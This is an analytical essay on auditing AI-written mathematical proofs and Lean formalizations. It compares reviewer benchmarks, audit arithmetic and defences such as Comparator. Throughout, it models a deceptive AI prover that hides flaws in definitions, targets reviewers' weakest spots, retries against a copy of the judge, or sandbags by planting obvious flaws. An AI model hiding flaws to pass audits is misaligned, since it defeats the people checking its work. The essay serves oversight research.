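Qiu and colleagues tested six models on the 197 cases in LeanReviewBench, including the 110 in which the formal and informal versions don't match. The reviewer sees the informal claim, the Lean statement and the definitions it depends on, but no proofs, and answers "aligned" or "misaligned".

Each model was tested with two prompts. One is a two-sentence instruction, and the other, from *ReForm* (2025), asks for a detailed comparison of variables, conditions and conclusions before the verdict. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall of the three largest models, and exclude cases where a model gave no usable answer.

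| Model | Prompt | Mismatches caught | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Short | 89 of 110 (81%) | 12 of 86 (14%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Detailed | 101 of 109 (93%) | 39 of 85 (46%) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Short | 61 of 110 (55%) | 9 of 86 (10%) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Detailed | 82 of 108 (76%) | 13 of 84 (15%) |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Short | 46 of 108 (43%) | 10 of 85 (12%) |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Detailed | 60 of 108 (56%) | 15 of 83 (18%) |

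GPT-6.1 Sol with the short prompt had the best accuracy (0.827) and the best F1 score (0.844), which combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of flags that were correct. With the detailed prompt, it caught 12 more mismatches but raised 27 more false alarms. An auditor who used the detailed prompt on 20 sound claims would have to recheck about nine of them. The extra work may be justified if missing a flaw would be serious, but people who keep finding nothing wrong tend to stop looking carefully.

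GPT-6 Astra, which drafted the answer key, comes from the same company as the best reviewer in the test. A human checked only the cases where its answer was uncertain or conflicted with the project's history of repairs. If both models miss the same mismatches, those could be counted as sound cases, and the measured detection rate would be too high.

A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. GPT-6 Astra checked the explanations behind the 101 mismatches that GPT-6.1 Sol caught with the detailed prompt, and found that 92 agreed with the answer key. In one case, the source required a finite integral domain, a number system with subtraction, but the Lean version also allowed systems without subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the statement for a different reason and dismissed this mismatch, claiming that any such system can be made into a field. That is false for the system containing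 only 0 and 1, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. There, 1 + x = 1 for every x, so nothing can be added to 1 to give 0, as a field requires. An auditor who trusted the explanation would have left the real flaw in place.

### Flaws planted in informal proofs

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested reviewers on 95 machine-generated informal proofs, each with one planted error. The proofs cover 15 fields, from algebra to economics. GPT-5.5 reviewed them in two ways. In holistic judging, it read the whole proof and gave one verdict.

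In structured judging, the proof is first rewritten as a series of lists, each containing what the argument has established so far. Every step from one list to the next needs a justification: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges check whether the justification accounts for everything that changed. If the argument relies on an unstated assumption, it should appear as a new entry with no justification.

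| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by structured judges | Caught by holistic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **All** | **95** | **90 (94.7%)** | **79 (83.2%)** |

The structured judges did better only on hidden premises and invented citations, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted from the format. For other errors, the rewriting reveals nothing that was hidden in the prose, and it can't expose a misreading of the problem, such as "at most" read as "at least". Saldivar and Slivinski compare such a misreading to the gap between a problem and its formal statement in Lean, which is where a flaw in a finished formalization would be.

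These conditions favored the reviewers. The structured judges' instructions warned them that language models fabricate things and told them to look for errors rather than confirm that the argument looked plausible. Saldivar and Slivinski, who designed the system, also wrote 24 flawed proofs by hand. The structured judges caught all 24, and the holistic judge caught 22. The designers knew how the judges worked, but they did not keep revising a flaw until the judges missed it. They list as a limitation that they did not test the system against a prover optimized to fool the judges.

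The full system did less well on natural errors. The model that supplied the answers got 30 of 185 expert-level exam questions wrong. The system declined to certify 22 of those 30 answers (73%), along with 58 of the 155 correct ones. These results aren't directly comparable with those for planted errors, because the system also declines when it can't express a sound argument in its format.

### Statements altered by rule or by a model

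Other researchers create flawed Lean statements by altering correct ones. In *FormalAlign*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) used fixed rules to produce 21 altered versions of each statement. In one example, the correct statement is that a cone with a base of 30 square units and a height of 6.5 units has a volume of 65. The rules change the 30 to 31, square the base in the volume formula, or replace an equals sign with "not equal".

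Each of those three changes makes the theorem false, so the altered theorem could not appear in a finished formalization. Another rule adds a variable that the theorem doesn't use, which leaves the meaning unchanged. Another pairs the problem with an unrelated theorem, which any reader would notice. So it is unsurprising that GPT-4, a model from 2023, accepted only about 4% to 12% of the altered statements, judging by the published precision and recall.

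*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a model instead of rules to create flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 received a correct statement and a list of 28 kinds of error, such as a missing constraint or a misused quantifier, and wrote a flawed version for each kind that applied. The team discarded versions that didn't compile, and the same model then checked the labels. The resulting errors are more like real ones than rule-generated errors are. But the altered statements didn't have to be provable, so this set too can include flaws that no finished formalization could contain.

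Some planted flaws are not real flaws. In *FLAWS* (2025), a study of scientific papers in general, human annotators judged 53 of 59 errors inserted by one model to be genuine, and 57 of 59 inserted by another. A reviewer who correctly passed one of the remaining insertions would be scored as having missed a flaw.

A planted flaw can also disappear before anyone reviews it. *FaithformBench* (2026) measures what happens when models translate altered proof steps into Lean. Lean can refute an altered step if the translation is faithful, but it proves the step if the model has silently corrected it. On the three harder sets of problems, one model's results shifted by about 9 to 11 percentage points from refuted to proved when the alterations came from fixed rules instead of a language model, probably because rule-made errors follow a pattern that a strong model recognizes and fixes. An outsider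 who used such a model to formalize somebody else's proof could get a valid Lean proof and no sign that the original was wrong.

### The same reviewers on both kinds of error

Wang and colleagues also ran their reviewers on two collections of natural errors, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA. For ConsistencyCheck, two Lean experts independently compared each formal statement with the original problem, and a third, senior expert settled disagreements. The bracketed figures in the table are approximate false-alarm rates calculated from the published scores. The calculation takes recall to mean the share of mismatched statements caught, as the make-up of the collections implies.

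| Reviewer | Planted errors | ConsistencyCheck | EPLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% (22%) | 49% (2%) | 30% (12%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81% (27%) | 73% (13%) | 44% (22%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% (57%) | 87% (38%) | 62% (36%) |

All three models caught a smaller share of the natural errors than of the planted ones. They also flagged fewer sound statements in both natural collections, so the lower catch rates may partly reflect fewer flags overall, not just errors that are harder to spot. On ConsistencyCheck, GPT-5.2's catch rate was only 3 percentage points lower than on planted errors, while its false-alarm rate was about 19 points lower, which is arguably a better performance.

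The fall on EPLA is harder to explain this way, but Wang and colleagues warn that its answer key has known faults. The share of flawed statements also differs, from about three quarters in the planted set to about a third in ConsistencyCheck, and a model that expects many flaws will flag more. Still, the results show that a detection rate measured on planted errors can be badly wrong for natural ones. The same Sonnet 4.6 reviewer caught 85% of planted errors but less than half of natural ones.

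### Auditors who write the flaws themselves

The most adversarial of these tests comes from software. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took real bug reports and had AI agents write a formal specification of what each repair must do. A verifier then checks programs against the specification. A wrong program can pass if the specification is too weak, much as a valid Lean proof can establish a weaker theorem than the one claimed.

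AI auditors who had not seen the official repair then attacked each specification in four ways. Ma and colleagues report results for 3,002 packages, each containing a specification and its supporting files.

| Auditor's task | Nothing found | Flaw found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unjustified step between the verified program and the real repair | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Write a wrong program that satisfies the specification | 2,997 | 2 | 2 |
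| Find a case where the specification and the bug report disagree | 3,002 | 0 | 0 |
| Work out the repair from the specification alone | 2,984 | 18 | 0 |

The table does not give a detection rate, because the pipeline revised the specification and audited it again whenever an attack succeeded during construction. Ma and colleagues therefore describe the low counts as close to zero "by construction". When they ran the same kind of audit on specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 had written without this process, the auditors rejected about half in one setting and 64% in another.

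Those rejections correlated with real failures. In the setting with 64%, the model also wrote a repair, which the auditors did not see. The repair failed the project's tests in 22% of the cases where the auditors had rejected the specification, and in 2% of those where they had accepted it. The most common fault was that a specification described part of the required behavior correctly and left out the rest.

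Ma and colleagues also made small mechanical changes to correct programs, one at a time, and the verifier rejected 99.17% of the 25,457 altered programs. Deliberate attacks could still pass verification. For example, one repair to the web framework Django must clear a record's identifier after deleting the record, and auditors found two wrong programs that satisfied an early version of the repair's specification. Both read the database's own counters, which the real program could do only by making an extra query.

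Ma and colleagues rewrote the specification so that no program could read the counters. Auditors then wrote 20 more candidates. The verifier rejected 18 of them, and the tools could not process another. The last one passed, but it was a correct program written differently.

The auditors in this test, much like a dishonest prover, knew the specification, could run the verifier, and could keep trying. The early version of the Django specification shows that this approach can work even when its writers are actively trying to prevent it.

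### Human reviewers

There is much less evidence about human reviewers. For *Sage* (2026), three annotators with Lean experience scored 45 formalizations, of which 25 compiled but contained subtle flaws such as a wrong summation index. An automated reviewer agreed with the human majority on 71.1% of the 45, but the human majority was the answer key, so the test cannot measure how many flaws the annotators missed. The experts in *FormalRx* classified errors with 86.2% accuracy, but they were not asked to find them.

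The *Annals* project at least shows that experts miss mistakes, since AI audits found some in 11 of its 50 files after mathematicians had reviewed them. But the project doesn't give a detection rate either, because nobody recorded how many mistakes the mathematicians had already caught.

### What the author of the flaw could do

The tests differ mainly in how much freedom they gave whoever or whatever produced the flaws.

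| Test | Source of the flaws | Knew the reviewer's method? | Could retry until a flaw passed? | What the reviewer expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanReviewBench | Project contributors, by accident | No | No | A yes-or-no question about each case |
| FormalAlign | Fixed rules | No | No | A judgment of how well each pair matched |
| FormalRx-Test | Claude Sonnet 4, from a list of error types | No | No | A yes-or-no question, then a diagnosis |
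| Theoria, 95 proofs | Machine-generated | Not optimized against the judges | No | Errors, for the structured judges |
| Theoria, 24 proofs | The system's designers | Yes | No | Errors, for the structured judges |
| SWE-Proof | AI auditors writing wrong programs | Yes | Yes | Not applicable, since a program gave the verdict |

Even a neutral yes-or-no question makes reviewers aware that a mismatch is a serious possibility. Reviewers of a celebrated proof, which most people believe is correct, may be less suspicious.

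Randomly altered statements are probably easier to catch than natural errors. Many are false or absurd, as in the cone example. Natural mistakes in published projects have also already got past their authors and often a reviewer, which random alterations have not. However, somebody eventually noticed most of the natural mistakes in LeanReviewBench, so they are probably easier to catch than the ones still undiscovered.

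Detection rates for honest and planted errors don't set a minimum for a capable adversary, because the adversary chooses which flaw to use. The holistic judge in *Theoria* caught 83% of the planted errors overall but only 62.5% of the hidden premises, so an author who knew this would plant a hidden premise. An author with a copy of the judge could do better by testing all 32 hidden premises and submitting one of the 12 it missed.

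As with proof checkers, adding reviewers leaves an author fewer flaws to choose from but may still leave some. The structured and holistic judges together caught 91 of the 95 errors, one more than the structured judges alone, which leaves four for an author who could test against both. A judge's verdict can vary between runs, so a flaw that passed once might be caught the next time. But an author with a copy of the judge can repeat the test and keep the flaws that pass most often.

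### The missing experiment

The most direct test of whether audits catch concealed flaws is missing. Someone would have to incentivize or train a strong model to hide a flaw in a large formalization, then give auditors a fixed amount of time and computing power to find it.

The flawed formalization should pass the Lean kernel's check, so the attacker would need to produce a complete Lean proof of a theorem that falls short of the published claim. Before the audit, the organizers should confirm that the theorem does fall short, for example by finding a case that the claim covers and the theorem doesn't, and keep a sealed record of the evidence. Confirming the flaw would prevent the problem in *FLAWS*, where some of the inserted errors were not errors.

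Auditors should also receive untouched formalizations and not know how many files contain planted flaws. Otherwise they could keep searching until they found something to object to, and nobody could measure their false alarms. They should get credit only for identifying the flaw, since GPT-6.1 Sol could reject a faulty statement while defending the part that was wrong.

The test should be run with an attacker that has no information about the audit, with one that is given the procedure, and with one that has a copy of the AI reviewers and can revise the flaw until they pass it. Comparing the three would show how far an audit depends on keeping its methods secret. The same auditors should search the same formalizations for natural mistakes and random alterations, which would avoid the differences between collections that complicate the *FormalRx* comparison.

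A convincing result would take many trials. Auditors with a 10% chance of missing each planted flaw would still find all of 30 flaws about 4% of the time, so finding them all would only just make a miss rate that high implausible. Thirty audits of large formalizations would be expensive, especially with human experts.

The attacker also has to try to plant flaws that are hard to find. A model that held back when asked to plant a flaw, or that planted an obvious one because its training discourages deception, would make the audit look stronger than it is. The organizers could check for this by having human experts plant some of the flaws, or by paying the model's developers to train it for the task, with a reward for every flaw the reviewers miss.

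## How much does an honest-error record overstate protection?

A record of honest errors can make an audit look several times safer than it is. In the first example below, the audit catches 92% of honest errors but only 40% of flaws hidden by an author who knows its weak points. Most honest errors fall where this audit is strong, so its weak points barely affect the average, but a deceptive author can target them. The rates in all the worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real audit.

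### The average and the weakest place

Suppose auditors divide a proof and its formalization into places where a flaw could be. Let hᵢ be the share of honest errors in place i, and dᵢ the detection rate there. The share of all honest errors that the audit finds is a weighted average:

h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

An author who wants a flaw to pass and knows the detection rates will choose the place with the lowest rate among those where a flaw would help. Against this author, the audit's detection rate is the smallest dᵢ among those places, regardless of how often honest people make errors in each.

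| Place | Share of honest errors | Detection rate | Found, per 1,000 errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 80% | 99% | 792 | 8 |
| Routine steps | 12% | 80% | 96 | 24 |
| Definitions | 8% | 40% | 32 | 48 |
| All places | 100% | 92% | 920 | 80 |

Definitions contain 8% of the honest errors, but about 3.5% of the ones the audit finds and 60% of the ones it misses.

Now suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI-written proofs contain a concealed flaw. If the audit found 92% of these flaws, four would pass, along with the 950 sound proofs. About 0.4% of the proofs with a clean audit (4 of 954) would then be flawed. But if every deceptive author used a definition, 30 flaws would pass and the share would be 3.1% (30 of 980), more than seven times as high. In general, if a share p of proofs contains a concealed flaw and the audit finds a share d of those flaws, the flawed share of the clean proofs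 is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The formula assumes that auditors eventually clear every sound proof. If they wrongly rejected one in ten, the 3.1% would become 3.4%.

The 40% may be too high, because it averages over all flaws in definitions. For example, the audit might find 70% of wrong formulas but only 10% of missing conditions, with the two equally common. An author who knows this will leave out a condition, and then 4.5% of the proofs the audit marks clean are flawed, hardly less than the 5% before the audit. A record that puts all definitions in one category can't show the difference between the two rates.

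Auditors can also limit where an author can hide a flaw. If outsiders fix the statement and its definitions in advance, as Mathlib's contributors did for the Riemann hypothesis, the author can't hide a flaw in a definition. The lowest remaining rate in the table is then 80%, which leaves about 1% of the clean proofs flawed. A complete formal proof also keeps the author from hiding flaws in the hard and routine steps, unless the checker has a fault.

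### An author who has to guess

An obvious objection is that a deceptive prover may not know the detection rates. It might never have seen these auditors at work, and they might not know the rates themselves. If it picks one of the three places at random, the detection rate is the plain average:

(0.99 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.73

A clean audit then leaves a 1.4% chance of a concealed flaw.

| How the author chooses a place | Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
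|---|---|---|
| As honest errors fall | 92% | 0.4% |
| At random | 73% | 1.4% |
| Knowing the rate for each place | 40% | 3.1% |
| Knowing the rate for each kind of flaw | 10% | 4.5% |

An author who knows nothing about the auditors is easier to catch, but hiding a flaw at random still carries more than three times the risk estimated from the honest record. This ignorance also matters less when the formalization is complete. An author who understands Lean knows that the kernel checks every step, and would avoid hiding a flaw in hard or routine steps even without information about the auditors. In this example that leaves definitions, so the rate returns to 40%.

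Training can lower the detection rate nearly as much as knowing the audit's detection rate in each place would, even if the model never learns those rates. Suppose a model's flaws start out evenly spread over the three places, and in each later round of training it distributes them in proportion to the flaws that passed the same audit in the round before. The detection rate falls from 73% in the first round to 51% in the second, 44% in the third and 41% in the fourth.

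### The rule in financial auditing

Accountants have long distinguished between looking for mistakes and looking for deceit. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, distinguishes fraud from error only by intention. It also states that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter, if it results from fraud rather than error. Procedures that work well for finding errors may not work for finding fraud.

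The risk is even higher when managers, rather than other employees, commit the fraud, because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls that would stop anyone else. An AI system that writes both a proof and the definitions under it is in a similar position. IAASB notes that automated processes may reduce accidental errors, but managers can still override them. Lean's kernel likewise removes accidental errors from the steps of a proof but doesn't restrict what the author defines.

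The standard gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the gap but not its size. The comparison is also imperfect because a financial auditor usually examines a sample of transactions and may be shown forged documents, whereas anyone can repeatedly re-check every step of a complete Lean proof. But mathematicians lack the many exposed frauds that accountants can study, as there is no confirmed case of an AI system deliberately hiding a flaw in a proof.

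Accountants guard against concealment partly by making audits unpredictable. The IAASB requires auditors to vary what they test, when and how much, because insiders who know the usual procedures can more easily conceal fraud. It suggests, for example, testing items that nobody had judged material, changing the sampling method and arriving unannounced.

Choosing the review method at random can raise the lowest detection rate without adding reviews. Suppose one method finds 90% of flaws in definitions and 40% of those in hypotheses, and another does the reverse. An author who knows which method will be used can put a flaw where the detection rate is only 40%. If the auditor instead picks between the methods with equal probability after the proof is submitted, the rate is 65% in both places. Random choice would not help if both methods missed the same flaws.

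### Formalizing part of a proof

Sampling at random is a simple way to be unpredictable, and a team without the time to formalize a whole proof could use it to choose which parts to do. Suppose an informal proof has 1,000 lemmas, and the team formalizes 100 of them at random, finding any error in those 100. If honest errors have made ten of the lemmas false, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

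1 − (900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.65

If the author has planted a single false lemma, the chance is 10%.

Each false lemma has the same 10% chance of being in the sample in both cases, but ten scattered errors give the team ten chances of a warning, and a team that finds one error will presumably check more of the proof. For a 95% chance of a warning, the team would have to formalize about 260 lemmas if there are ten errors, but 950 if there is one planted flaw. A deceptive author therefore has good reason to use as few false lemmas as possible, because using three instead of one would raise the chance of discovery in a sample of 100 from 10% to 27%.

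In practice, a team would probably choose the lemmas that look hardest, which is sensible if the author is honest. If seven of the ten errors are among the 100 hardest lemmas, formalizing those 100 lemmas finds all seven, while a random sample of the same size finds one on average. But this method would miss a flaw planted in an easy lemma, however many proofs the team audited.

A compromise is to formalize the 50 hardest lemmas and a random 50 of the other 950. The chance of catching a flaw in one of those 950 is then only 5.3%. The team has to draw the random 50 after the author has handed over the final text. Otherwise the author can move the flaw to a lemma that the team has not drawn.

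These numbers are a strong reason to finish the formalization. Formalizing a random 900 of the 1,000 lemmas would still miss a single planted flaw one time in ten, and formalizing the last 100 removes that chance.

### Four days and two places

Finishing the formalization does not help with definitions, so somebody has to read them. Auditors with limited time must decide how much to spend on each place, a problem that search theory also addresses. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the field to the US Navy's hunt for hostile submarines during the Second World War.

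The usual model assumes that a searcher in the right place has the same small chance of success in every short stretch of effort. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the consequence by cutting a ship's track into many equal pieces and multiplying the chances of failure. With suitable units, the chance of finding the target after t days is:

1 − e⁻ᵗ

This gives 63% after one day, 86% after two and 95% after three. Each further day adds less.

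Suppose an auditor has four days for two places, which contain 90% and 10% of honest errors. Spending t days on the common place finds this share of honest errors:

0.9(1 − e⁻ᵗ) + 0.1(1 − e⁻⁽⁴⁻ᵗ⁾)

The best split is the one where a little more time in either place would raise the detection of honest errors equally, so 0.9e⁻ᵗ = 0.1e⁻⁽⁴⁻ᵗ⁾. This gives t = 2 + ½ ln 9, or about 3.10 days in the common place, and leaves 0.90 days for the rare one. The audit then detects 95.5% of errors in the common place and 59.4% in the rare one, or 91.9% of honest errors overall. An informed adversary would hide a flaw in the rare place, where the audit has a 59.4% chance of finding it.

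If the auditor instead spends two days on each place, the catch rate is 86.5% for both honest errors and concealed flaws. The adversary's chance of success falls from 40.6% to 13.5%, but the share of honest errors the audit misses rises from 8.1% to 13.5%. The gap between the two plans depends on the time available.

| Total time | Best split for honest errors: common place | Same split: rare place | Honest errors found | Equal time: both places, and honest errors found |
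|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 86.5% | 0% | 77.8% | 63.2% |
| 4 days | 95.5% | 59.4% | 91.9% | 86.5% |
| 8 days | 99.4% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% |

With two days, the best plan for honest errors allots no time to the rare place. Hong gives the general formula, under which the rare place gets no time until the total exceeds ln 9, about 2.2 days. So an auditor with little time who sensibly follows the record of honest errors can leave a place unprotected.

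The choice matters less when auditors have more time. Auditors who divide their time equally need about five days to find as many honest errors as they would find in four days with the best plan.

Hong distinguishes the detection probability a searcher expects, averaged over beliefs about where the target is, from the true probability of detecting the target at its actual location. The plan that maximizes the expected probability may not maximize the true one. A searcher can't be sure of maximizing the true probability, because that would require putting all the effort where the target is, and the searcher doesn't know where that is. Hong's targets are lost submarines and aircraft, which did not choose their positions to defeat the search plan.

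Nakai (1988), in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria*, solves the version in which the target chooses where to hide. The searcher does best by making the chance of missing the target equal in every place. Spending equal time in each place achieves this only if all the places are equally quick to search. Suppose flaws in the rare place take twice as long to find, so that the detection rate there after t days is 1 − e⁻ᵗᐟ². Two days in each place would then give detection rates of 86.5% in the quick place and 63.2% in the slow one. By Nakai's formula, the auditor should spend 1.33 days on the quick place and 2.67 on the slow one, for a rate of 73.6% in both.

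Auditors who think deception unlikely may not want to equalize detection rates. In the version with equally quick places, if honest errors account for 90% of the harm that undetected flaws would do and informed adversaries for 10%, the split that prevents the most harm is about 2.7 days in the common place and 1.3 in the rare one. It finds 91.3% of honest errors, slightly fewer than the 91.9% found by the best plan for honest errors alone, but raises the detection rate in the rare place from 59% to 72%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the first few hours that an auditor moves to the rare place. Equal time is the best split only if adversaries account for at least 44% of the harm.

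All of this depends on the exponential model, which may not fit mathematical review. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) warned that the model suits many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere. The model implies that anyone who keeps looking in the right place will eventually find the flaw, but a reviewer who doesn't know a Mathlib convention can read the same definition for a week and see nothing wrong. If a reviewer can't recognize 30% of the flaws in a place, their detection rate there can't exceed 70%, and extra days would be better used on a different reviewer or method.

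### When clean audits add up

Auditors often repeat a check to gain confidence. Suppose three teams, each of which detects 40% of flaws, examine the definitions in a proof and find nothing. How much confidence this justifies depends on why teams miss flaws.

If each team has an independent 40% chance of noticing any given flaw, all three miss it with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and three clean reports lower a 5% chance of a concealed flaw to 1.1%. But the 40% could instead mean that every team notices the same 40% of flaws and misses the rest. Then the first clean report lowers the chance to 3.1%, and the other two don't change it. If the author would submit a flaw only after testing that it passes these audit methods, three clean reports are certain with or without a flaw, so the chance remains 5%.

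Multiplying miss rates is correct only in the first case, and the Collatz episode showed that even checks with unrelated faults can fail together. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Mark Adams accepts diversity as an argument but warns auditors not to rely on it too heavily when the diversity isn't real, for example when the same team wrote both theorem provers. Adams also advises auditors to assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent error is improbable. Auditors who multiply miss rates measured on honest errors are making the argument Adams advises against.

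A long run of clean audits on different proofs has a similar weakness. Suppose auditors check 100 proofs by one system and find no concealed flaw. They can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the system's proofs contain a concealed flaw the audit would catch. To get a limit for all concealed flaws, they have to divide this limit by the detection rate. The result is still about 3% if the detection rate is 92%, but it rises to about 7% if the rate is 40% and about 30% if the rate is 10%.

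### Counting flaws from the overlap between reviewers

Capture-recapture is a more careful way to estimate what reviewers have missed. Biologists devised it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain in a document after inspection. If two reviewers work independently and mostly find the same errors, few errors are probably left. If they find mostly different ones, many are. When the first reviewer finds a errors, the second finds b, and c of these are the same, the estimated total is:

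a × b / c

The simplest version of the method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose a document contains 100 ordinary errors and 20 concealed flaws, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding any given ordinary error but only a 5% chance of finding any given concealed flaw. On average, each reviewer finds 81 errors, including 64 that the other also finds, which gives an estimated total of about 102. Together they have found about 98 different errors, so they conclude that four or five remain. The actual number remaining is about 22, of which 18 are concealed flaws.

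Concealed flaws hardly affect the estimate because the reviewers rarely find them. If the reviewers found none of the 20, the estimate would be the same as for a document without them.

Capture-recapture tends to underestimate the number of errors even when they are honest. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, explain that this happens because software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based partly on experience, but that is less promising for concealed flaws, since nobody has experience of how many remain. Using more reviewers also helps. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

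### Estimating the rate from planted flaws

A test with planted flaws avoids part of this problem, because the organizers know how many flaws there are. If a separate team plants 30 flaws in definitions and the auditors find 24, the estimated detection rate for such flaws is 80%. With only 30 flaws, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 61% to 92%. If the prior chance of a concealed flaw is 5%, a clean audit lowers it to about 1% at the estimated detection rate, or about 2% at the lower end of the interval.

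Whoever plants the flaws needs to be separate from the auditors, who would tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already look for. They should also be separate from the prover's developer, who gains if the audit looks strong. They should plant enough flaws in each place to estimate the detection rate there, since an average over all places would repeat the original mistake.

Using the lowest detection rate can understate protection, because a rate can be low by chance. Suppose auditors have an 80% chance of catching any given flaw in each of four places, and the team plants ten flaws in each. There is about a 40% chance that the auditors will find six or fewer in at least one place, making it look much weaker than the others. The team can check whether a low result was due to chance by planting a new set of flaws in that place.

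The same test can estimate how many flaws were already in the formalization if those flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones. If the auditors find 80% of the planted flaws and eight others, the estimate is that there were ten others and two remain. This estimate fails if an author chose the other flaws because they are harder to find.

For the same reason, the 80% probably overstates how often auditors would catch concealed flaws. It depends on the planters' skill as well as the auditors', and a strong prover may know the subject better than the planters or have far more time to search for a flaw that passes. Sampling error aside, auditors should treat a detection rate from planted flaws as an upper limit on how often they would catch flaws concealed by any author more capable than the planters.

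## What does an audit that assumes a dishonest author look like?

In an audit that assumes a dishonest author, outsiders decide what the theorem has to state, re-check the proof on their own machines, and test every definition the author wrote. This leaves the author almost nowhere to hide a flaw if the theorem needs no new definitions, as with the Riemann hypothesis. An audit of a theorem that needs dozens of new definitions still depends on how well somebody reads them.

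### Adams and the Kepler conjecture

In 2016 Adams proposed that independent experts audit large formalizations, and tried the idea on the machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture. Auditors of that project had a practical reason to assume malicious intent, because Hales had split the main text of the proof into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for a formal proof of each. Around ten people contributed. Someone paid by the lemma has a motive to exploit a loophole, and so does a manager with a deadline, so an auditor can't dismiss a possible exploit just because it is unlikely to happen by accident.

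The auditor builds what Adams calls a correctness case, modeled on the safety cases engineers write for safety-critical equipment. It is an argument, backed by evidence, that a complete and correct formal proof of the original theorem exists. The auditor may therefore repair small mistakes and does not have to show that the team's files are right in every detail. Adams also wants the argument to be simple, so it is better to avoid a tool with a known weakness than to explain why the team happened to use it safely.

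The audit has three stages:

1. Run the project in the software its authors used, and identify the final theorem.
2. Export the inferences as data and replay them in a more trustworthy system.
3. In that system, examine the display settings, the axioms, the final theorem and every definition it depends on.

The display settings matter because some proof assistants can print one formula so that it looks like another, and a reviewer who read only the printed version would approve the wrong theorem. Nobody has to read the proof files, which run to about 450,000 lines for the main text of the Kepler proof.

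Adams audited only that main text. Replaying it took about 3.5 hours and exporting it about seven. Two receiving systems then accepted the export, with no added axioms, and displayed the same final theorem, which is that the Kepler conjecture holds if three other results do. Those results came from separate computations, one of which took about 5,000 hours across about 600 sessions. Adams did not audit them, and thought auditing the whole project would need substantial rework and perhaps a month of processing.

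The formal statement of the conjecture is a good example of what a reviewer has to work out. It describes a packing of spheres of radius 1 by the set of their centers, any two of which must be at least 2 apart. For each packing there must be a constant c such that, for every radius r of at least 1, the number N of centers within distance r of the origin satisfies:

N ≤ πr³/√18 + c·r²

Density does not appear in this formula. But each sphere has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the spheres fill a share of roughly N/r³. Dividing both sides by r³ gives:

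N/r³ ≤ π/√18 + c/r

As r grows, c/r goes to zero, leaving Kepler's bound of π/√18, or about 74%. The reviewer must also check that c comes before r in the statement, since the reverse order would make the theorem trivial.

Adams checked this statement and the definition of a packing, then named several other definitions that a full audit would have to examine, including those of distance and of a ball. Adams had also worked on the Kepler project and did not regard the audit as independent.

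The paper also contains a planted flaw. Adams printed a fragment of the project's code in which he had made a true formula false by changing an exponent from 2 to 4, and challenged readers to explain how the proof assistant could have accepted it. It could do so because a function elsewhere in the project could bypass the kernel. An auditor reading files of up to 5,000 lines would probably miss that function, but the altered file fails to build when someone tries to export the proof. This is encouraging, though it is a single flaw chosen by the person who designed the audit. The flaw was also in the software, where replaying the proof helps, rather than in a definition.

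### What each measure rules out

Auditors of Lean proofs now have tools for most of what Adams wanted, and some further measures that are aimed at definitions.

| Measure | Flaw it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor fixes the statement beforehand | A statement weakened to suit the proof | The auditor's own statement is wrong |
| Comparator matches the proof to that statement | A proof of something else, or one that uses extra axioms | The kernel or the sandbox has a fault |
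| Definitions come from an established library | Definitions tailored to the proof | Someone misreads a library convention |
| People review all statement dependencies | Wrong definitions that the reviewers recognize | The reviewers overlook one |
| A second party formalizes the statement without seeing the first version | Errors that only one party makes | Both parties misread the claim in the same way |
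| Someone proves known consequences and examples from new definitions | Definitions that cannot deliver those results | The tests do not touch the flaw |
| People audit only goals and definitions, as with Prove2Me | None by itself | Agents add definitions after the review |

To use Comparator, the auditor writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with a placeholder for its proof. The prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, exports it as data, and compares every definition the statement uses in the two versions. A prover that has changed a definition deep in the dependencies fails this comparison, even if the text of the theorem is identical. Comparator then checks the axioms and replays the proof in Lean's kernel, and in nanoda if the auditor enables it. Lean's developers built the tool for competitions in which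 AI systems solve olympiad problems for prizes.

Lean's manual calls Comparator the gold standard but considers it necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards. That advice is hard to reconcile with the fact that the manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An AI-written proof of a famous conjecture is surely a high-risk case, even without a prize. The manual also warns that a person may word the challenge file wrongly or misleadingly, and Comparator cannot detect this.

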